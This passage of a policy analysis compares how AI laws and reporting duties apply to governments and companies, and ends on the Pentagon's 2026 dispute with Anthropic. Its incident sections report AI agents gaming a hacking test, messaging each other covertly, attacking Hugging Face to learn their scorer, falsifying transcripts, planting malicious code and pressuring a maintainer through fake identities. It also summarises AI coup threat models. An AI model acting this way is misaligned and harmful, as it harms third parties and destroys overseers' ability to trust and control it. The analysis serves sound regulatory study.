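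The word "exclusively" refers to the purposes for which someone supplies or uses the system, not to everything it could do. Recital 24 of the Act explains how this works for dual-use systems. Suppose a company builds software that analyses drone footage:

| Who uses the software | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Only the army | The software is outside the Act |
| The army and a civilian rescue service | The company must comply as provider, but the army's own use remains excluded |
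| The army, which later lends it to the police | The police use is covered, and the police must make sure the software complies |

The Act applies to a company that sells a general-purpose model to the public, even if the company also sells it to a defence ministry. But a ministry that trained an equally capable model could be excluded from the Act by reserving the model for military work, even if it could also write school essays or help design a pathogen. The ministry would lose this exclusion if it let the tax office use the model.

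The military exclusion covers AI systems, meaning finished applications, but the Act's duties on frontier developers apply to those who place general-purpose models on the EU market. A ministry that kept its model to itself would probably not count as placing it on the market, so those duties would probably not apply even without the exclusion.

The line between national security and policing will be hard to draw in practice. The rules cover law enforcement and treat some of its AI as high-risk. A domestic intelligence service might use a model to find terrorists, then give the results to the police for an ordinary prosecution. Its lawyers would have a strong incentive to describe the whole project as national security, and an outside regulator might not be able to learn enough to challenge them.

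### The June 2026 order

The US federal government has no equivalent of SB 53. Its main frontier AI policy is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order focuses on hacking and directs agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

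Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether a model it is developing is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

A weakness of the voluntary approach, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is that important developers could decline to take part. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could get its way by other means.

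### The action against Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

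The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past some of Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

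The order's legal basis was shaky. Commerce relied on a power to notify a particular company, by confidential letter, that it needs a licence for certain exports. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries, while the letter covered foreign nationals in general. Fable's users also receive only answers, not the model's weights or code, so it is doubtful that Anthropic was exporting the model. Commerce could reply that foreign rivals can train their own models on large numbers of answers. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order.

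On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it reportedly received approval for a general release in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these events amount to licensing in practice. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but its argument is persuasive, because a company that has seen the government remove a rival's product overnight is unlikely to treat a request for early access as optional.

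It is harder to say how the system works now, because the administration did not publish the framework it reportedly finished in August. In October, Adam Conner, who wrote that analysis, was still asking which models the framework covers (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, 2026).

### Do government-built models face a counterpart?

The June order does not require agencies to submit their own models for testing. The NSA's threshold could apply to any AI model, and a national laboratory might count as a developer that can volunteer for testing. But the order is written for developers outside the government. It describes protecting the developer's intellectual property and giving "the Federal Government" access, which would make little sense for a model the government already owned.

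The closest counterpart is a national security memorandum that Trump issued three days later. According to the Congressional Research Service, it tells national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and comply with the law. It also aims to give those agencies broad access to the most advanced models. The agencies themselves are therefore responsible for ensuring that systems they want to use quickly meet the safety standard.

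Early access brings in testers who did not build the model and have no stake in its launch, which would be useful even for a model the government owns. The government doesn't need a formal right of access just to find out what its own model can do, but a model trained by the Department of Energy would benefit from the NSA's scrutiny as much as Anthropic's did from the government's. The president could order such a review at any time, but could also cancel it. If the administration decided to release a dangerous model of its own, the Commerce Department would be unlikely to stop it.

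### Would a superintelligence ban bind federal agencies?

A bill in Congress could apply more evenly to companies and governments. Its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, write in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that "no person or entity" could develop or deploy superintelligent AI. The definition includes AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and AI capable of disempowering humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models.

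The sponsors' phrase uses the word "entity," which is broader than "person." US courts presume that "person" in a federal statute does not include the government. In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), for example, the Supreme Court held that a federal agency was not a "person" entitled to use certain procedures for challenging patents. "Entity" could include an agency, but the sponsors' phrase does not settle whether the bill covers agencies. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders presents the bill as a way to hold AI companies to their own statements about safety, so a court might decide that Congress meant the bill for companies.

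An explicit reference to federal agencies would remove the doubt. Without one, the Pentagon could argue that it may build what the bill forbids everyone else to build. That would be a serious defect, because the ban is justified by the danger of the technology, and a superintelligent system would be no safer if the Pentagon owned it.

### Why the exceptions exist

Legislators explained some of these exceptions and left others unexplained.

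| Exception | Probable reason | Evidence for the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful federal activity, in California and New York | Limits on states' power over the federal government | Inferred; California's records show only that it was one of the changes made to answer opponents |
| Federal contracts, in California | Secrecy, and sparing companies from conflicting orders | Inferred from the clause |
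| The $500 million threshold | Sparing smaller companies | Documented in SB 53's findings |
| Government bodies, in New York | Companies build the frontier models | Inferred from the findings, which discuss the major developers |
| Universities and Empire AI, in New York | Freedom of research, and protecting a state project | Inferred from the clauses |
| Military and national security uses, in the EU | Member states' responsibility for national security, and the special needs of defence | Documented in Recital 24 |
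| No review of government-built models in the June order | The government can already examine its own models | Inferred |

The exclusion of lawful federal activity probably has more than one cause. Both states exclude federal activity but not their own, which suggests that the drafters were worried about federal supremacy rather than protecting governments in general. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection names business groups, and no federal agency, among the bill's opponents. Companies that sell AI to the military had their own reason to want the exclusion, because it meant they would not have to publish assessments of what the military might lawfully do with their products.

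Only the European exclusion comes with a stated argument for treating a government activity differently. That argument is about who should make the rules for defence, and it doesn't show that military AI is safer. The American exceptions exist mostly because no public body had built a frontier model when legislators wrote the rules.

California could correct its revenue threshold through SB 53's yearly review of definitions. The review must consider how to make "large frontier developer" apply to "well-resourced" developers, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. But a threshold based on spending instead would still cover a public laboratory only if the legislature also made clear that a public body can be a "person".

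## Who must report an AI incident, and to whom?

California, New York and the EU require certain AI developers to report serious incidents to a regulator. US federal agencies must report breaches of their computer security, but no general rule seems to require them to report AI incidents as such. The definition of an incident matters as much as who has to report it. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company's servers, and a California official said the attack did not meet the state's reporting threshold.

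### The rules compared

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, the police or another suitable authority | Anonymised totals each year, from 2027 |
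| RAISE Act (New York) | Frontier developers, but not government bodies | The same four kinds | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has happened; 24 hours for imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority | Anonymised totals each year, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits in days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish |
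| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, whom deployers must alert | Serious incidents | 15 days at most; 10 after a death; 2 for the widest breaches or disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | No duty to publish |
| Federal Information Security Modernization Act (US) | Federal agencies | Threats to the agency's data or computers, and violations of its security policies | One hour under federal guidelines; 7 days to tell Congress of a major incident | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and Congress | Yearly totals |

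New York's deadline is shorter than California's and harder to put off. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company could delay its report by saying it was still investigating. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* starts the 72 hours once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Both states allow developers to correct an early report but don't require them to.

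Neither state's reports are open to the public. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records act, according to the text in AGORA. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information. This report must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The office may share individual reports with the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but if an AI agent attacked a company's servers, that company would have no right to see the report about the attack. Because so few companies build frontier models, anonymity will be hard to preserve, so the office may disclose very little.

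The EU has two separate reporting duties. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, a label for the most capable ones. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, quotes its wording, which requires providers to report possible corrective measures as well as the incident. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as those for assessing benefit claims, whose providers report to national authorities (Latham & Watkins, 2025). A deployer that identifies a serious incident, whether it is a benefits office or a bank, must tell the provider immediately, which means within 24 hours according to Freshfields. However, the EU has postponed most of its high-risk rules until December 2027, so Article 73 will probably apply to few systems before then.

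The US federal duty requires agencies to report computer security breaches, whatever the cause. It covers systems that contractors run for an agency, but national security systems have separate arrangements. Under this law, an agency would have to report a chatbot that leaked its files, but not an AI tool that wrongly refused a thousand people a benefit without a security breach. The White House memo on high-impact AI, M-25-21, would require the agency to monitor that tool, but its minimum practices don't include reporting failures to an outside body.

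### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, through a hacking test called ExploitGym. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking.

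The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that unintended flaws in the test made some tasks impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they discovered that they could leave messages for one another in the software that supplied their code packages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

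The agents had already worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they believed the automated scorer would read the transcripts of their actions and reject answers they had got by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built a check that read the transcripts for cheating.

The agents carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a news report quoted in the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

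METR's account has limits. OpenAI chose which dates METR could examine and could remove confidential information from the report. METR did not investigate how well OpenAI had responded or what the company knew about earlier warning signs.

### Did OpenAI have to report it?

SB 53 has four triggers, and three of them require physical injury or enormous losses.

| Trigger | Did the attack meet it? |
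|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, causing death or injury | No. There were no reports of death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No. The known harm was far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but there were no reports of death or injury |
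| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguably |

The attack involved the kind of conduct the second trigger covers, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models evading their developer's control. But the harm was too small to meet the trigger. Even a collapse in Hugging Face's value would not have counted, since the law excludes losses in the value of shares.

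The fourth trigger is much closer to being met. METR found that agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. Some made a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained such fakes, all small in scale.

OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, which is neither a control nor a form of monitoring. But a developer also needs accurate transcripts to find out what its agents have been doing. SB 53's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the deception trigger, and only if the test was "designed to elicit this behavior", so it is narrower than KQED suggests in reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not whether models would deceive OpenAI.

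The hardest question is whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The falsifications were minor, but hundreds of agents were attacking a real company at the time, and some had learned to falsify the evidence. That seems like enough reason for a cautious company to have filed a report.

California officials disagreed. At a hearing on 10 August, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident had not met the threshold. The legislator questioning him then listed the law's thresholds for revenue, deaths and damage but left out deception, as did the background paper for the hearing. METR published its evidence of tampering sixteen days after the hearing. The office also told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to require a report of every cyber incident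 at an AI company. That is true but doesn't explain why the deception trigger wouldn't apply.

If OpenAI had discovered the deception by 21 July, and the trigger applied, its report would have been due in California by 5 August. If New York's law had been in force, the report would have been due there by 24 July. New York uses the same four triggers as California, so its law would have required an earlier report but would not have covered more kinds of incidents.

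It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident in Europe. Article 55 applies once a provider has put a model on the EU market, and OpenAI said it had never released the model chiefly responsible, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, also took part. If Sol was on the EU market, OpenAI might have owed a report on its role. OpenAI has signed the EU's voluntary code, which allows five days to report cybersecurity breaches and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The five-day limit seems to fit better. The Commission could not have fined OpenAI for a late report in July, because its power to fine these providers began in August. Article 73 would not have applied, since a hacking test isn't a high-risk use.

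OpenAI did file a report with the Commission about a different incident. Its agents had taken over a disused German wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. The Next Web notes that nobody has shown any measurable harm. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met the deadline. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the regulator, discovered what the agents were doing, and a duty to report does little if the developer doesn't notice the incident.

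In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wants developers to monitor for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That description would cover the Hugging Face attack because it doesn't require a death. California has other ways to act after an incident, and it later sued OpenAI over the attack, but a lawsuit doesn't give the state early warning.

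### The incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. On 30 July it announced that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In August it found a fourth case, from January, which the first search had missed because it left out some transcripts. Anthropic (2026) then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

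All four cases came from hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it had no internet access, but the partner's system was connected by mistake. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to get into a security company's database.

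Anthropic notified the affected organisations. SB 53 probably did not require a report, because no injuries were reported and Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal what it had done. Oddly, the deception trigger means that a model's open attack on a company may create no duty to report, while the same attack might if the model also falsified its logs.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe it was in a simulation. By September it had concluded that Claude had been reckless and tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real. Even an honest report filed within 72 hours could easily have given the wrong cause, which is a good reason to require a second report after the investigation.

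### The incident at the UK's AI Security Institute

The closest real example of a government laboratory running such a test comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute shut down the test within about an hour, then reviewed all 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

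In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

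AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the companies' safety filters, as testers commonly do to measure a model's full abilities. It had not told the agents to avoid real people and had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. AISI accepted that it had been too slow to reconsider these risks as models improved.

AISI itself disclosed the incident on 4 August, a week after discovering it. It also told GitHub, which hosted the project, and contacted other affected parties. In its account, AISI doesn't mention any legal duty to disclose, so publication appears voluntary. Anthropic mentions the incident in its September assessment but doesn't count it among the four, because it happened in AISI's testing, and planned to study it separately.

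SB 53 would probably not have required Anthropic to report it either, even though the law covers incidents "pertaining to" a developer's models, not just those in the developer's own tests. Nobody was hurt, and the law requires reports of deception only when a model deceives its developer, but Mythos 5 deceived members of the public while a government body was testing it.

AISI was at least as open as the companies, and it published sooner than California's 15-day limit would have required. But AISI exists partly to tell people about AI risks, which includes publishing incidents like this one. A military laboratory would have much stronger reasons to keep an incident secret.

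### If a US government laboratory had run OpenAI's test

Suppose a US government laboratory had run ExploitGym on a frontier model it had built, and its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. New York's law excludes government bodies, and the EU's duty would not apply if the laboratory had kept the model off the European market. SB 53 might not apply to a federal laboratory. Even if it did, its exclusion for lawful federal activity could rule out reporting under the catastrophe and deception triggers, though not under the two that depend on death or injury. But the laboratory might struggle to show that breaking into a company's servers was lawful.

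Federal cybersecurity law could require a faster report than any of the AI laws. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and moved from machine to machine inside the company's research network. If agents did that in a government laboratory, they would almost certainly violate its security policies, and the laboratory would have about an hour to report the breach after its security team identified it.

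That report would go to people whose main concern is protecting government networks. It might describe the flaw the agents had exploited but leave out that hundreds of them had worked together or faked their transcripts, which other AI developers would need to know.

If the laboratory had instead been testing OpenAI's model, SB 53 would place any duty to report on OpenAI. But OpenAI might not know about the incident unless the laboratory told it, and SB 53 doesn't require testers to tell developers.

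### Should one scheme cover both sectors?

The main argument for a single reporting scheme is that companies and governments are making the same mistakes. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all ran hacking tests without the usual filters, and none stopped its agents before they reached real systems. Mythos 5 caused the worst incident at both Anthropic and AISI, so investigators would learn more by studying the two incidents together. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that also covers companies, already lists the UK incident under *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)*.

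A shared scheme would also help victims. The maintainer who received messages from fake people would have faced the same danger whether a company or a government ran the agent. Hugging Face had to deal with an attack before anyone could tell it whose agents were responsible. A central office receiving reports from both sectors could match an unexplained intrusion to a test that had gone wrong.

Publishing a report of an incident doesn't guarantee that others will act on it. Anthropic checked its records after OpenAI's announcement, but AISI's agents began taking unsanctioned actions on the live internet on 25 July, four days after that announcement. A reporting office should therefore be able to send specific warnings to every organisation running similar tests, instead of waiting to publish yearly totals.

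One such proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, which SANS describes as an independent organisation that would include developers, customers, researchers and government representatives. It would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, warn those affected and use repeated failures to develop shared safeguards. Including near misses would be a big improvement on SB 53. Snow told the California hearing that OpenAI had seen similar behaviour from its agents in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and a report then might have prevented the attack.

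According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine serious incidents too, and to check whether a particular stage of training caused the behaviour. Such investigations would be as useful for a ministry's model as for a company's.

Classified work raises the strongest objection to a single scheme. A report on a military model could reveal what the model can do, which systems it was being trained against, or a software flaw that an intelligence agency wanted to keep secret. Even without seeing the report, a rival government that knew an agency had filed one could infer that the agency was testing such a model. Anonymised totals wouldn't hide much if only one or two agencies were building frontier models.

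A separate national-security channel could solve much of this problem. The agency would report to an office with security clearance, under the same definitions and deadlines that apply to companies. That office would remove mission details and pass on a technical warning, for example that AI agents can communicate through a particular kind of package software. The agency would not have to report its deliberate hacking operations, but it would have to report an AI agent that attacked a target nobody had chosen.

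California and New York can each already accept a federal reporting scheme in place of their own if it is at least as strict. New York, unlike California, would still require copies of the reports. These clauses apply only to reports from developers the state laws already cover, so Congress itself would have to extend the federal scheme to government agencies.

The cleared office would need to be independent of the agencies that report to it. The Department of Energy already collects reports of incidents at its own nuclear sites, but an agency that both runs a programme and decides what outsiders may learn about it has an obvious reason to classify embarrassing failures. Warning victims would be even harder. If a military agent accidentally broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would need to know quickly, and the agency might be able to explain how to secure the network without admitting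 who had broken in.

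## Does the power of the state justify stricter duties on governments?

The case for stricter duties on governments starts from their power to imprison people, deport them, tax them or stop the benefits they live on. It goes roughly like this:

1. People can't take their custom elsewhere. Someone refused a loan can try another bank, but no rival office will pay a benefit that the state has stopped.
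2. Official mistakes are hard to challenge. Sovereign immunity can block a claim for damages, and officials can classify the evidence.
3. Anyone with this much power over people who can't leave should have to justify using it, preferably in advance.
4. AI raises the stakes, because one faulty model can affect hundreds of thousands of people before anybody notices.
5. Governments should therefore meet stricter safety duties than companies before they act through AI.

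The power of the state is a convincing reason for stricter duties on governments when they use software to help decide who gets a benefit or who goes to prison. It is much less convincing when they train a model, because training by itself coerces nobody.

### Human rights and due process

Human rights treaties bind states directly. If a government detains people arbitrarily because of a faulty algorithm, it breaches its obligations under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Companies are not parties to that treaty. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, states have a duty to protect human rights and companies have a responsibility to respect them. The principles don't make that responsibility legally binding, although national laws can.

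But a state must also protect people from one another, which usually means regulating companies. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the right to life obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how likely that is. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which governments shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before acting against a potentially irreversible harm. They concede that lawyers still debate the principle's legal content. If they are right, a government that regulated its own departments strictly but left frontier companies alone would be failing in its duties. Human rights law supports holding the state directly responsible for its own AI, but it doesn't justify weaker duties for private developers.

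The US Constitution's guarantee of due process is a more practical version of the argument. It restricts governments, but rarely private companies. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must offer a hearing before they stop someone's welfare payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it held that courts should decide how much procedure is enough by weighing what the person stands to lose, how likely the current procedure is to lead to a mistake, how much an extra safeguard would help, and what that safeguard would cost the government.

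Testing before launch is a natural safeguard for automated decisions, because software repeats the same mistake for everyone it processes and a hearing protects only one person at a time. A benefits office, for example, might avoid thousands of wrongful demands at little cost by comparing a sample of the software's results with payslips. By the same reasoning, software that recommends library books would need far less testing, because its mistakes do less harm.

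### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly demanded that tens of thousands of parents repay childcare benefits. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 victims, up from an early estimate of about 26,000. Many were told to repay tens of thousands of euros. Officials treated the rules as all-or-nothing, so a parent who couldn't prove she had paid a few hundred euros of her share of the fees might have to return a whole year's benefit.

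From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to score applications for the risk of errors, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the system gave them no reason for the score. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million, less than €70 for each recognised victim, for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

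The scandal had causes other than AI. The wrongful demands began eight years before the algorithm came into use. Officials, not software, decided to stop payments, and judges approved the harsh repayment rule. Investigators also cut off whole groups of families for using the same childminding agency.

Journalists, a lawyer for some of the parents and two members of parliament gradually exposed what had happened. In October 2019 the country's highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing rule, which it had upheld for years. A parliamentary inquiry followed, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

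### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the income that benefit claimants had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the figures didn't match and the claimant couldn't explain the difference, the scheme divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed unemployment benefit for the second half, correctly reporting that she was earning nothing. The averaging method would spread her income evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights when she was out of work. She would get a demand to repay money she had been entitled to.

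Robodebt did simple calculations and didn't learn from data, so it wasn't AI in the modern sense. Automation mattered because of the scale it allowed. Staff had previously used mismatches to choose which cases to investigate, and could ask employers for missing details. Under Robodebt, claimants had to find years-old payslips themselves, and the number of notices reportedly rose from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week.

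When Australia's Federal Court approved the settlement of a class action in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A royal commission later heard from two mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts.

Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law, but the scheme went ahead. It ended after Deanna Amato, a claimant represented by Victoria Legal Aid, challenged her debt in court. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded her case.

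Both scandals involved people who depended on the state and couldn't easily prove it wrong. Neither shows that governments need special rules that cover only AI. Canada's directive covers simple rule-based software, so it would have applied to a scheme like Robodebt. The US memo on high-impact AI probably wouldn't have, because its definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people.

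### AI agents and unlawful orders

Some officials objected. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority, advised in a 2017 memo that the authority had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. The authority didn't follow her advice, but the memo later became important evidence. Officials who object to a bad policy may not be able to stop it, but they can refuse to take part or leave a record.

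A government needs many people to carry out its orders, and some of them will refuse plainly illegal ones. Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents could remove this check, because they might obey. The article calls an agent that will break the law for its boss an "AI henchman". Like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit, such an agent would obey the law whenever breaking it was too risky.

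*Law-Following AI* proposes placing legal duties on AI agents themselves, without giving them rights, and requiring developers to design them to refuse illegal orders. For many private uses, the threat of fines and lawsuits might be enough to discourage people from building or using AI henchmen. For government work, the paper recommends a stricter rule that anyone who wants to deploy an agent must first demonstrate that it follows the law, partly because immunity weakens the threat of a lawsuit.

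*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a sufficiently capable AI workforce could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation people have always needed to seize power. The paper describes three ways this could happen. A leader could openly make AI systems loyal to himself. Someone could secretly build a loyalty into a model during training, and it might survive in military systems based on that model. Or a small group could keep the best AI to itself and use it to plan a coup, hack opponents or develop weapons. That group could come from a company as easily as from a government.

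| Proposal | Duties on governments | Duties on companies |
|---|---|---|
| *Law-Following AI* | Demonstrate that an agent follows the law before deploying it | Face fines and liability for lawless agents; demonstrate compliance in advance for some high-stakes uses |
| Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar | Buy military AI from several suppliers; prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup; keep government AI from serving partisan interests; oversee developers | Train models not to help with coups and put this in government contracts; check models for secret loyalties; secure them even against senior executives; share information about capabilities |

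The coup proposals assign much of the work to developers because a model would acquire a secret loyalty during training, before any government uses it. A government that trained its own model would need to take on the duties of both developer and government. It would also be checking that model for loyalty to its own leaders, which is a good reason to bring in testers who don't report to them.

Law-following agents would stop some abuses but not others. An agent that checked the law carefully might have refused to run Robodebt, but it might also have enforced the Dutch repayment rule for years, because the highest administrative court said the rule was lawful. Someone also has to tell the agent what the law means. If the government's own lawyers do this, a leader who wants an illegal order carried out needs only one compliant lawyer. The article leaves open which laws agents should follow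 and how much legal risk they should be allowed to take.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A 2026 dispute concerned uses of AI that may be lawful but that a developer considers dangerous. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits and couldn't directly see how the department used Claude.

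In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, and argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would label the company a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

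Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth then formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic was the first American company to receive this designation, and as of September the only one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

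Two courts have reached different results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The department had suggested that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, but Lin found undisputed evidence that Anthropic could not access a model once the department had deployed it. She concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company due process. She also noted that a senior official wrote to Anthropic just after the designation that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Her ruling set aside one designation and blocked the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, but left the department free to end its own contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

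On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. The second statute covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, and the majority held that good intentions make no difference. Anthropic can't change a deployed model, but it shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and the department will need new versions. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the statute was aimed at deliberate subversion and deception, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the majority was wrong to rely on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

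On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court will probably agree, as Morse predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal in the California case was also unresolved in October. For now, the Department of War can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but the wider bans remain blocked.

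### Should a supplier be able to limit the military?

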